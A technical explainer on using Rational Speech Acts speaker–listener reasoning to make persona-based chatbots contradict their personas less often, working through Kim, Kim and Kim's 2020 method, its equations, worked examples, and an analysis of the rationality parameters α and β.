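# Rational Speech Acts in chatbots: using speaker and listener rationality to reduce self-contradiction

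## Persona chatbots, self-contradiction and the Rational Speech Acts model

Rational Speech Acts (RSA) is a family of mathematical models of conversation in which a speaker chooses words by working out how a listener would interpret them, and a listener interprets words by working out why a speaker would have chosen them. Cognitive scientists built the models to explain how people use language. *Will I Sound Like Me?* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2020) uses RSA to make chatbots contradict themselves less often. The method leaves the trained chatbot unchanged and adjusts the probability of each next word according to how well an imagined listener could tell from that word which character is speaking. Two numbers, the speaker rationality α and the listener rationality β, set the strength of the effect.

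### What counts as a contradiction

The character is a *persona*, which is a short set of first-person sentences, such as "I have five cats", that the chatbot's replies should fit. A chatbot with that persona would contradict it by telling a user that it has never owned a pet. A chatbot can also contradict its own earlier words. In a real example from *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020), a bot tells a user that it is a stay-at-home mom. When the user asks how many kids it has, the bot replies that it has none yet but plans to marry soon. Either reply would be plausible on its own. Nie and colleagues argue that such contradictions make users trust a chatbot less, and they point out that the largest chatbots in 2020, with up to 9.4 billion parameters, still had this problem.

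Few of these errors are strictly logical contradictions. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses a looser definition, under which two statements conflict if the same persona is unlikely to make both. "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" conflict by this standard, although a few people are both. Because the definition is based on likelihood, a probabilistic remedy suits the problem.

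### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model writes a reply one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the persona, the conversation and the reply so far. The program then picks a token and adds it to the reply. The persona affects the reply only through these probabilities, and basic generation doesn't check the finished reply against the persona.

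*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of n tokens to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\Big)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and the perplexity of a single token is one divided by its probability. Kim and colleagues use perplexity to show a chatbot making poor use of its persona, which includes the sentence "I am a blonde girl with short hair". In the reply that a human wrote for this persona, the word "blonde" had a perplexity of 461.6, or a probability of about 0.2%. In a reply that contradicts the persona, the word "brown" had a perplexity of 17.25, or a probability of about 6%. The comparison is imperfect because different words precede the two colours, but a model that made good use of the persona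 should give "blonde" a higher probability than it did here.

### PersonaChat and natural language inference

Most research on the problem uses PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between paid online workers that Zhang, Dinan and colleagues introduced in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018). One group of workers wrote 1,155 personas, each made up of at least five short sentences such as "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming." The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each a persona that the other couldn't see, and asked them to chat and get to know each other. This produced 10,907 dialogues with 162,064 utterances.

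How PersonaChat was collected affects what a model can learn from it. Early on, the workers talked about their own personas too much, so Zhang and colleagues told them to ask questions as well as answer them. The chat software also rejected messages that copied the persona's sentences. Human replies therefore tend to express the persona indirectly, and many have nothing to do with it. The chats are short, with a minimum of six to eight turns for each person, and the characters are invented. The chats show how people play a part for a few minutes, which is easier than staying consistent over weeks.

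Researchers use *natural language inference* (NLI) to count contradictions without having people read every reply. An NLI model classifies a pair of sentences as entailment (the second follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. Welleck and colleagues built a set of labelled pairs from PersonaChat. In one pair, a sentence that mentions "my chess tournaments" entails "i like to play chess". In another, a sentence saying the speaker does not enjoy preparing food contradicts one saying the speaker likes to cook. A sentence about an old car paired with one about pets is labelled neutral.

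NLI models are useful for judging consistency, but their accuracy depends heavily on their training data. The best model that Welleck and colleagues trained on their own pairs labelled 92% of a human-checked test set correctly. Another model, trained on sentences from image captions, scored 47% on the same test, where always choosing the most common label would score 35%. An NLI-based remedy for contradiction therefore needs labelled dialogue, whereas the 2020 method needs none, which is part of its appeal. Researchers still use the three NLI labels, and *MoCoRP* (2025) describes consistency between persona and reply in those terms.

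### The standard RSA model

RSA began as a model of human communication and was later applied to chatbots. The philosopher H. P. Grice argued that speakers cooperate with their listeners, and that listeners rely on this to work out what a speaker means. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned part of that idea into equations and tested them on a *reference game*. Two players see the same few objects. The speaker says one word, and the listener guesses which object the speaker has in mind.

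Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may say "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". If the speaker says "blue", the word literally fits both the blue square and the blue circle. But the listener has reason to lean towards the square, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle" and left no doubt.

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, lay out the model that captures this reasoning. It starts from a *literal listener*, who knows only which words are true of which objects:

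$$L_{\text{lit}}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\cdot [\![u]\!](s)$$

Here s is an object, u is a word, and P(s) is the listener's belief about the object before hearing anything. The term in double brackets is 1 if the word is true of the object and 0 if it is not. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values are divided by their total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

A *pragmatic speaker* chooses words by their effect on the literal listener:

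$$S_{\text{prag}}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_{\text{lit}}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

C(u) is the cost of the word, for instance its length. If all words cost the same, the formula reduces to the literal listener's probability for the right object, raised to the power α, the rationality parameter. The speaker almost always picks the most informative word when α is large, and picks almost at random among the true words when α is near 0. *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) calls α an inverse temperature, a term from physics for a parameter that controls how random a choice is.

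Finally, a *pragmatic listener* reasons backwards from the word to the speaker who chose it:

$$L_{\text{prag}}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\cdot S_{\text{prag}}(u \mid s)$$

In this game, prior beliefs are equal and there are no costs. On hearing "circle", the literal listener is certain that the speaker means the blue circle. On hearing "blue", the same listener gives each blue object a probability of 0.5. A speaker who means the blue circle therefore gives "circle" a weight of 1 and "blue" a weight of 0.5 to the power α, so at α = 1 this speaker says "blue" one time in three. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time whatever α is, because "blue" and "square" are equally ambiguous. On hearing "blue", the pragmatic listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33) = 0.60.

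At α = 4, the weight of "blue" for the circle falls to 1/16. A speaker who means the circle says "blue" only 1 time in 17, and the listener's probability for the blue square rises to about 0.89.

| On the word "blue" | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Chance that a speaker who means this object says "blue", α = 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
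| Pragmatic listener's belief, α = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Chance that a speaker who means this object says "blue", α = 4 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief, α = 4 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |

The listener's probability for the blue square is (2^α + 1) / (2^α + 3), which rises from one half towards 1 as α increases from 0. The word and its literal meaning stay the same, but the listener gives more weight to the fact that the speaker did not say "circle".

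### Do people reason this way?

Frank and Goodman ran the game online with 745 people, who each completed one trial. One group bet on the word a speaker would use and another on the object a speaker meant. A third group bet on the object without knowing the word, which measured the prior. In the *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), they describe α as "decision noise" and fix it at 1. The model's predictions correlated with people's bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners.

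The listener figure is less impressive than it looks. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) re-examined the original items in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*. In about a third of them the literal meaning already settled the answer, and in about 40% reasoning could not settle it. Only about 17% allowed the kind of inference that favours the blue square. In their own experiments, a literal listener with the same prior predicted people's guesses as well as RSA did. Speakers did choose informative words, but listeners rarely took that into account.

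The model's account of speakers is also in doubt. Monroe and Potts (2015), in *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model*, note that real speakers are often redundant or vague where the model predicts efficiency. A chatbot can still benefit from an imagined listener, even if real listeners reason differently, provided that the imagined listener helps it choose better words.

### From shapes to neural networks

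A more pressing obstacle for engineers was that the 2012 model needs a table of which words are true of which objects and a list of everything the speaker could say. People can write both by hand for three shapes, but not for ordinary language. Monroe and Potts replaced the table with a classifier that learned which attributes go with which words from people's descriptions of furniture and faces.

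Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, moved on to whole sentences. Their system had to describe a target cartoon scene so that a person could tell it from another scene, the *distractor*. One neural network, the speaker, was not shown the distractor and proposed 100 captions. A second network, the listener, scored how well each caption picked out the target. People chose the right scene 81% of the time with the system's captions, compared with 64% with ordinary captions and 69% with an earlier method for contrasting images. Captions chosen on the listener's score alone were accurate but somewhat unnatural, so Andreas and Klein had to give the speaker's score a small weight to restore fluency. The same trade-off appears in chatbots when α is high.

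Proposing 100 captions helps only if a good one is among them. *Pragmatically Informative Image Captioning with Character-Level Inference* (Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts, 2018) avoids this problem by applying RSA to each character as the caption is written, so the system weighs about 30 possible next characters instead of all possible captions. It also starts the chain of reasoning from a speaker instead of a literal listener. The trained captioning network is the base speaker, S0. Bayes' rule turns it into a listener, L0, which infers the image S0 was most probably describing. The pragmatic speaker, S1, then favours words that lead L0 to the right image.

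In their example, the target is a red bus and the distractor is a bus of another colour. S0 is equally likely to describe the red bus as "bus" or "red bus", but can truthfully describe the other only as "bus". A listener who reads "bus" therefore gives the red bus a probability of 1/3, while one who reads "red bus" gives it a probability of 1. With α = 1, S1 writes "red bus" three times out of four.

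In tests with ten similar images, captions from the character-by-character version identified the target 68% of the time, up from 49% for the base speaker. Another neural network judged the captions. A word-by-word version, which is closer to how a chatbot writes, improved only from 58% to 61%, but it also used a simpler search and a lower α. With the simpler search, the character version also reached only 61%, so using words instead of characters may not explain the difference.

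In earlier RSA work, the listener mostly had to identify something visual. *Pragmatically Informative Text Generation* (Shen, Fried and colleagues, 2019) used text instead. Its system summarized news articles sentence by sentence, choosing words that would let a listener tell the source sentence from the one before it. This brought a modest gain of 0.2 to 0.5 points on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with human summaries. By the time *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the field, researchers had also applied RSA to translation and to giving and following instructions.

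### The persona as the thing to identify

Kim and colleagues replaced the three shapes with three personas: the chatbot's own and two distractors from other conversations. The imaginary listener hears a reply that grows token by token instead of a single word. If a user asks about pets, "yes, I do" fits many personas, like "blue" in the game, while "yes, five cats" points to one. A reply that denies having pets points to a different persona, so the method makes its words less likely.

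Moving from shapes to personas loses a safeguard. In the original game, a false word has a probability of exactly zero, so the speaker never uses it, and α only affects the choice among true words. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues note that a neural captioning network gives some probability to untrue captions, and a chatbot likewise gives some to words that contradict its persona. In the chatbot version, a contradiction becomes less likely only to the extent that it would lead the listener to infer a different persona, which depends on the other personas the listener can choose from.

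## How an imagined listener changes each word the chatbot picks

Kim and colleagues intervene after the chatbot assigns a probability to every possible next token and before it picks one. They compare each probability with the ones the same chatbot would assign if it had a different persona.

### The three equations

The calculation starts from the base speaker, S0, which is the unmodified chatbot. S0(uₜ | i, h, u₍<ₜ₎) is the probability it gives to the token uₜ, where i is the persona, h is the conversation so far and u₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the reply already written.

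The imaginary listener, L0, works in the opposite direction. It starts from a token and gives each persona a probability of being the one that is speaking:

$$L_0(i \mid h, u_{\le t}, p_t) = \frac{S_0(u_t \mid i, h, u_{<t})^{\beta}\; p_t(i)}{\sum_{i' \in \mathcal{I}} S_0(u_t \mid i', h, u_{<t})^{\beta}\; p_t(i')} \qquad (1)$$

𝓘 is the world, which in the main experiments contains the true persona and two distractors. The world prior, pₜ(i), is the listener's belief in persona i before the token arrives. The exponent β is the listener rationality. At β = 1 the equation is Bayes' rule, and with a smaller β each token changes the listener's belief less.

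The pragmatic speaker, S1, combines the two:

$$S_1(u_t \mid i, h, u_{<t}) \propto L_0(i \mid h, u_{\le t}, p_t)^{\alpha} \times S_0(u_t \mid i, h, u_{<t}) \qquad (2)$$

Here i is the true persona, and the speaker rationality α sets how much the listener's belief matters. Wang and Demberg (2024), in *RSA-Control*, use a rule of the same form to steer language models away from toxic text and towards simpler or more formal summaries. They write it as a sum of logarithms, which in the notation used here is

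$$\log S_1 = \log S_0 + \alpha \log L_0 + \text{constant}$$

Each token then has one score for how well it continues the text and another for how clearly it signals the persona, and α sets their relative weight.

Once the program has picked a token, the listener's updated belief becomes the prior for the next one:

$$p_{t+1}(i) = L_0(i \mid h, u_{\le t}, p_t) \qquad (3)$$

The whole procedure is short:

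1. Give every persona in the world the same prior, which is 1/3 in a world of three.
2. Run the base speaker once for each persona, with the same conversation and the same partial reply. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
3. For every token, use Equation 1 to find the listener's probability for the true persona.
4. Raise that probability to the power α and multiply it by the base speaker's probability for the token under the true persona (Equation 2).
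5. Add the token with the highest result to the reply.
6. Update the prior for all the personas with Equation 3, and return to step 2 until the reply is complete.

Step 5 is known as greedy decoding. It involves no chance, so the same conversation with the same world always produces the same reply.

The listener interprets each token as if the base speaker had chosen it, and doesn't account for a speaker that picks words to reveal its persona. One could add a second listener that does, and a second speaker that plans for that listener. Wang and Demberg tried extra layers in their own system and found that they had much the same effect as a higher α, so stopping after one layer seems reasonable.

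A speaker chooses one token at a time as a shortcut, because it can't compare every possible reply. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 10⁴³ possible ten-word sequences. The alternative is to choose from a short list of complete candidates. In captioning, Cohn-Gordon and colleagues examined the cases where the pragmatic caption identified the target image and the ordinary caption did not. In 66% of them, the pragmatic caption was not among the base speaker's top 50, so a list of that length would have missed it.

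In the stepwise method, the listener judges only the words so far, so a token that looks harmless can commit the reply to a sentence with no good ending. Greedy decoding never goes back to change that token.

### Brown or blonde

In this example, a chatbot's persona has blonde hair, and its reply so far reads "My hair is". The numbers are invented, and the world contains only one distractor to keep the arithmetic short.

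| | "brown" | "blonde" |
|---|---|---|
| Base speaker's probability, true persona | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Base speaker's probability, distractor persona | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Listener's probability for the true persona | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Weight at α = 1 | 0.129 | 0.083 |
| Weight at α = 2 | 0.055 | 0.069 |

Without an imagined listener, the chatbot says "brown" and contradicts its persona. A three-to-one preference for the wrong word is realistic. Kim and colleagues examined the contradictory replies that chatbots had ranked first. The contradicting words had an average perplexity of 106.7, compared with 280.1 for the matching words in the human replies (lower perplexity means the model found the words more likely).

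With a uniform prior and β = 1, a listener who hears "brown" gives the true persona a probability of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40) = 0.43. A listener who hears "blonde" gives it 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02) = 0.83. At α = 1 the chatbot still says "brown", because 0.43 × 0.30 is more than 0.83 × 0.10. At α = 2 it squares the listener's probabilities, so the weights become 0.055 for "brown" and 0.069 for "blonde", and it says "blonde".

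"Brown" loses because the distractor makes it more likely than the true persona does. The calculation doesn't compare the word with the persona's sentence about blonde hair. If the distractor had given "brown" a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.40, the listener's figure would have been 0.60 and the weight at α = 2 would have been 0.108, enough for the chatbot to say "brown".

The method can also avoid a contradiction without expressing the persona. Suppose the base speaker also gives the word "long" a probability of 0.30 under both personas. The word doesn't help the listener distinguish the personas, so the listener's probability stays at 0.50. At α = 2, the weight is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, which is higher than the weight of either colour. The chatbot would say that its hair is long, which is consistent with being blonde but doesn't show it.

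### How the listener's belief builds up

After the chatbot says "blonde", Equation 3 raises the prior for the true persona from 0.50 to 0.83. This changes how strongly the listener affects the choice of later words. The next table uses the same invented probabilities for "brown" and "blonde", and α = 2, but assumes the listener already leans toward or away from the true persona when the chatbot chooses between them.

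| Prior for the true persona | Listener's probability after "brown" | Listener's probability after "blonde" | Weight of "brown" | Weight of "blonde" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.055 | 0.069 |
| 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.187 | 0.092 |

The chatbot prefers "blonde" to "brown" by about five to one if the reply has so far sounded like the distractor. Once the reply has established the true persona, it prefers "brown" by two to one, because one word barely changes the belief of a listener who is nearly sure of the speaker. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues intended this effect for captions, where a speaker who has already convinced the listener has less need to keep being informative.

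That is sensible for captions, since a reader who has identified the picture needs no more help, but it suits a persona less well. A chatbot that opens with a sentence about its five cats may convince the listener straight away, and is then less protected against stating the wrong hair colour later in the same reply. The procedure starts each reply from a uniform prior, so the effect doesn't build up over a conversation.

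Kim and colleagues changed the update so that the base speaker's probability for the latest token counts only once (Equation 3). In the belief that Cohn-Gordon and colleagues carried forward, it counts twice, which gives that token extra influence relative to the words before it.

### Why the listener needs no training

The imaginary listener doesn't have to learn from examples, as a separate program for guessing the persona from text would, because the base speaker already holds the information it needs. The chatbot can calculate how likely a word is for a given persona, and Bayes' rule turns that into how likely a persona is for a given word. *Perspective-taking and Pragmatics for Generating Empathetic Responses Focused on Emotion Causes* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2021), a follow-up on empathetic replies, describes this listener, L0, as "simply a distribution computed in Bayesian fashion, not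 another separate model". The only additional training is optional, for a component that selects the distractors.

Shen and colleagues built both a listener derived from the speaker and one trained separately, so their results give some idea of what is lost by skipping the training. When describing a restaurant from a list of facts, the base speaker scored 66.5 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human descriptions. The derived listener raised the score to 67.8, and the trained listener raised it to 68.6. On news summaries, the derived listener did slightly better than the trained one. The trained listener could also judge only complete sentences, so it had to choose among finished candidates, whereas the derived listener can influence every word.

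The listener can help identify the right persona even though it is built from a chatbot that makes poor use of personas. It relies on the ratios between a word's probabilities under different personas, which can be informative even when the probabilities themselves are badly off. In the real example from the previous section, the word "blonde" had a probability of only about 0.2% under the right persona. If its probability under a distractor persona had been 0.02%, a listener with a uniform prior over the two would have assigned 91% probability to the right one. The method can therefore amplify a weak sensitivity to the persona, but if the persona doesn't change the base speaker's probability for a word, that word gives the listener no information.

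The saving in training is partly offset by extra computation in every conversation. Equation 1 needs the base speaker's probability for each token under every persona in the world, so the model must run separately for each persona. With three personas, a reply of 20 tokens takes 60 runs instead of 20. Kim and colleagues note that the model can process different personas in parallel, so the delay needn't triple even though the computation roughly does.

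The listener can come from a different model than the speaker, which could reduce the computation needed. In their experiments on toxic text, Wang and Demberg based the listener on the smallest version of the language model GPT-2, whatever the size of the GPT-2 speaker. They chose it because it detected toxicity more accurately than the larger versions.

Their listener also receives different information. When the task is to summarize an article, they hide the article from the listener because the reader of a summary usually hasn't read the original. The listener in Equation 1 does receive the conversation history h, which fits a chat, where both sides have read the earlier messages. Unlike any real user, it also has the full text of three personas, one of which must be the speaker's.

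### The link to human self-consciousness

Kim and colleagues took the idea from social psychology. They argue that people try to be consistent without being trained on labelled examples of contradictions, because they want their beliefs and behaviour to agree and check themselves by imagining how they come across. Psychologists call this awareness *public self-consciousness*. Hoyle's encyclopedia entry *Self-Consciousness, Private Vs. Public* defines it as a tendency to focus on oneself from the viewpoint of "real or imagined others". Private self-consciousness is attention to one's own thoughts and feelings. Psychologists have measured both since 1975 with a questionnaire that includes statements such as "I'm usually aware of my appearance".

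In an earlier workshop version, *Public Self-Consciousness for Endowing Consistent Persona to Dialogue Agents*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2020) add that people who contradict themselves risk confusing or angering others and may be punished socially. The full paper cites a 1991 study by Doherty and Schlenker, who found that people with high public self-consciousness tend to act more consistently with what is known about them.

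In Hoyle's account, people high in *private* self-consciousness hold to their opinions when challenged, and their attitudes better predict their behaviour, whereas people high in public self-consciousness are more likely to give in to group pressure. A person who cares about appearances may therefore stay in character in front of one audience and change to please another. The imaginary listener can't make a chatbot change in this way, because its target is always the assigned persona and it has no preferences for the chatbot to satisfy. The human findings explain where the idea of an imaginary listener came from, but they are weak evidence that it will work in a chatbot.

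Kim and colleagues call S1 the "self-conscious" speaker, but stress that they don't mean self-consciousness in the philosophical sense of being aware that one exists. An illustration in the workshop version shows the chatbot thinking "What will he think of me?" The equations contain the chatbot's own word probabilities under a few different personas and a rule for comparing them, but no such thought and no model of the particular user.

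### Using earlier replies in place of the persona

The equations work with any text i that the base speaker takes into account. Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the persona with the chatbot's own earlier replies. The listener then infers which set of earlier replies the new one belongs with, and the chatbot favours words that help the listener identify its own set.

This addresses contradictions that no persona sentence covers, such as when the bot claimed to be a stay-at-home mom and then said it had no kids. With the earlier claim as i, a reply denying that it has children should be more likely under someone else's earlier replies than under the bot's own, so the words in that reply would lose weight.

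Kim and colleagues tested this version on persona chats and on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations in which one person describes an emotional experience and the other responds. They had the chatbot play the person describing the experience, who has to keep the details consistent without a persona to refer to. Earlier replies are a less reliable standard than a persona, which is fixed in advance. If an earlier reply was a mistake, this version would encourage the chatbot to stick to it.

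The 2021 follow-up puts the dialogue context in the same position, this time to get the chatbot to respond to the cause of the other person's feelings instead of offering generic sympathy. Kim and colleagues made distractors by copying the context and replacing the words that a second model had picked out as the likely cause. In their example, "I was sick from the flu" becomes "I was laughing from the relief". Only those words differ, so the listener can tell the two versions apart only from a reply that mentions the illness. "How was your week?" would fit both about equally well and gain little, while a question about the flu would gain a lot.

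## What the mathematics says the two rationality parameters do

Kim and colleagues chose α and β by trying several values of each and keeping the ones that scored best. Much of what the two parameters do can be derived from Equations 1 to 3 without any experiment. For β, the algebra contradicts the explanation in the 2020 paper. All logarithms below are natural.

### α sets a price on leaving the base speaker

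Equation 2 is the solution to an optimisation problem. Let q be any probability distribution over the next token. The pragmatic speaker S1 is the q that maximises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_q[\log L_0] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,S_0)$$

The first term is α times the average log-probability that the listener assigns to the true persona when the tokens come from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of q log(q/S0) over all tokens, where S0 is the base speaker. It is zero when q equals S0 and grows as q moves away from it.

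The proof is short. Both terms are averages over q, so they combine into one sum:

$$\sum_u q(u)\log\frac{S_0(u)\,L_0(u)^{\alpha}}{q(u)} \;=\; \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,S_1), \qquad Z=\sum_u S_0(u)\,L_0(u)^{\alpha}$$

Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes at q = S1.

The 2020 paper does not give this result, but *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives its general form. It considers language models fine-tuned to earn a reward while paying a penalty for drifting from the original model. To get the best such model, divide the reward by the weight of the penalty, take the exponential, and multiply the original model by the result. With log L0 as the reward and 1/α as the weight, this is Equation 2. *CRAFT* (2026), which applies the same kind of speaker to cooperating agents, credits Nguyen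 with the corresponding link between fine-tuning on human feedback and a speaker that consults a listener. Korbak and colleagues optimise whole texts, whereas Kim and colleagues optimise each token in turn, and a series of best tokens need not make the best reply.

In the hair example, if "brown" and "blonde" are the only options, the base speaker's probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 become 75% and 25%. At α = 2, the pragmatic speaker says "brown" 44% of the time and "blonde" 56%. This raises the average of log L0 by 0.20, which counts double, and adds 0.21 in divergence from the base speaker. Always saying "blonde" would raise the doubled term by 1.00 but add 1.39 in divergence, so the optimal speaker still sometimes says "brown". Greedy decoding always picks the likelier word, so it would produce "blonde" every time.

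At α = 0 the listener has no effect and S1 equals S0. As α becomes very large, all the probability moves to the token for which the listener assigns the highest probability to the true persona, even if that token fits the sentence badly. Korbak and colleagues describe the same collapse in models trained on reward without a KL penalty, which lose fluency and variety. In the chatbot, Kim and colleagues saw replies break up into fragments of the persona.

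Between these limits, α can lower a token's weight by more than it can raise it, so at moderate α the method is better at suppressing words than at promoting them. The listener's probability can't exceed 1, so a token can gain at most a factor of (1/p)^α over one that leaves the listener's belief at its prior p. With three personas and a uniform prior, that maximum is 9 at α = 2, which Kim and colleagues used on PersonaChat, and 6,561 at α = 8, which they used to rank candidate replies on Dialogue NLI. The penalty has no such cap, because the listener's probability can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

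### How large α must be to change a word

Under greedy decoding, α affects the reply only when it changes which token comes first. "Blonde" overtakes "brown" once α exceeds

$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{\log\big(S_0(\text{brown})/S_0(\text{blonde})\big)}{\log\big(L_0(\text{blonde})/L_0(\text{brown})\big)}$$

The numerator is the base speaker's preference for the wrong word, here log 3. The denominator is how much better "blonde" identifies the persona than the wrong word does. The next table uses the invented probabilities from the earlier example (0.30 and 0.10 under the true persona, 0.40 and 0.02 under the distractor) in all but its last two rows.

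| Situation | Listener after "brown" | Listener after "blonde" | α needed for "blonde" |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, prior 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1.65 |
| β = 0.5, prior 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| β = 2, prior 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 1.12 |
| β = 1, prior 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| β = 1, prior 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.99 | about 19 |
| β = 1, prior 0.50, distractor gives the same 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none is enough |
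| β = 1, prior 0.50, distractor gives 0.35 and 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 2.99 |

For a single token, lowering β has much the same effect as lowering α, since both weaken the listener's influence. At β = 0, no token changes the listener's probabilities, so α has no effect.

In the last two rows, the distractor persona doesn't mention hair. It might describe a man who owns a boat, for instance. Given such a persona, the base speaker uses its default probabilities for hair colours. If the true persona hasn't moved the speaker from those defaults, the listener stays at 0.50 after either word, and no value of α corrects the speaker. If the true persona has made "blonde" somewhat more likely than usual, this distractor does help, but less than one with brown hair.

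### β weighs all the tokens equally

To see what β does over a whole reply, compare the listener's probabilities for the true persona i and a distractor j. The denominators in Equation 1 cancel, and Equation 3 makes each prior the result of the step before. Substituting back to the first token gives

$$\log\frac{L_0(i)}{L_0(j)} = \log\frac{p_1(i)}{p_1(j)} + \beta\sum_{s=1}^{t}\log\frac{S_0(u_s\mid i,h,u_{<s})}{S_0(u_s\mid j,h,u_{<s})}$$

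The first term on the right is zero because the reply starts from a uniform prior, so every token, old or new, has the same weight β. For a given text, β therefore changes how much probability the listener assigns to the most probable persona, but not which persona that is.

This sum is a standard result in statistics, although Kim and colleagues don't write it out. *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (2022) derives it for a learner working out which model produced a series of observations. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) lists some of its names, including "tempered posteriors", and notes that statisticians often use such an exponent to protect against a wrong model. This is a good reason to set β below 1 in a chatbot, because a chatbot's word probabilities are a poor guide to how people with different personas talk.

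Over a whole reply, raising β doesn't change the balance between old and new tokens, because the same β multiplies the new evidence and the evidence already in the prior. Kim and colleagues (2020) instead say that a large β lets the current token override the accumulated prior, so that the listener ignores earlier words. This is true of a single step if the prior stays fixed.

Suppose one word is five times as likely under the true persona as under the distractor, and another is four times as likely under the distractor. After both words, the listener's belief in the true persona is 0.56 at β = 1, 0.61 at β = 2 and 0.71 at β = 4, regardless of their order. A listener that used only the latest word would favor the distractor if the word favoring it came second.

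A listener does become short-sighted if the exponent weakens the prior instead, but Equation 1 has no exponent on the prior. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who give too little weight to their earlier beliefs at each update, and finds that their beliefs reflect the most recent signals.

The same algebra applies to the older update, which counts the latest token twice at each step. By the time the listener evaluates a new candidate at β = 1, every earlier token has been counted twice, while the candidate counts once. The older update therefore makes the listener overconfident in the evidence from earlier tokens.

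The listener's overconfidence may also explain why Kim and colleagues measured lower accuracy at large β. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) notes that a very large exponent concentrates belief on the hypothesis that best fits the data. At β = 4, a single word that is twice as likely under the true persona raises the listener's belief in that persona from 50% to 94%.

### A convinced listener stops correcting

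With two personas, let r be the log-ratio of a candidate token's probabilities under the true persona and the distractor. Differentiating α log L0 with respect to r gives the strength of the push on that token:

$$\frac{\partial\,(\alpha\log L_0)}{\partial r}=\alpha\beta\,(1-L_0)$$

This formula, also absent from the 2020 paper, explains the jump from 1.65 to about 19 in the table above. The push is half of αβ when the listener is undecided, and a twentieth of αβ when the listener's belief is 0.95. With more distractors, the penalty for sounding like distractor j is αβ times the listener's belief in j, so a distractor no longer gives protection once the listener has ruled it out.

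The push returns slowly if the reply begins to sound like the distractor. "Brown" is only a third more likely under the distractor, so a listener at 0.95 would need about ten such words to return to an even split.

A smaller β delays this saturation but weakens the push at the start. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), a method for steering text towards a chosen tone or topic, instead divides the exponent by the number of tokens so far, so the listener averages its evidence rather than adding it up. Krause and colleagues say they do this because it works more robustly for texts of different lengths. The next table compares the push on a neutral candidate when α = 1 and each earlier token has been about 65% more likely under the true persona (a log-ratio of 0.5). The averaged version leaves out an additional scale factor that Krause and colleagues train.

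| Earlier tokens | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | Evidence averaged over length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.055 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.014 | 0.018 |

At β = 1 the listener has practically no influence by the twentieth token. PersonaChat replies are short, which limits the damage there.

Another possible remedy is to vary α, which Wang and Demberg recalculate for every token. They compare the leading candidates with and without a basic level of control, and add more control if the basic level has barely raised the listener's belief or barely reduced the fit to the content. Once the listener is nearly certain, basic control changes almost nothing, so their rule moves α towards its maximum. The increase is too small to cancel saturation. In one of their toxicity tests, α could rise from 10 to 20, which doubles the push, but a rise in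 the listener's belief from 0.50 to 0.99 divides it by fifty.

### Deeper reasoning need not help

Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved a related result for standard RSA, in which speaker and listener can go on reasoning about each other for many rounds. Each round improves, or at least never worsens, the quantity

$$\mathcal{G}_\alpha = H_S(U\mid M)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_S[V_L]$$

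V is the utility of a word, which is the listener's log-probability for the right meaning minus the word's cost. H is the entropy of the speaker's choices, which is high when the speaker picks words almost at random. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret high entropy as low effort, because choosing words precisely takes work.

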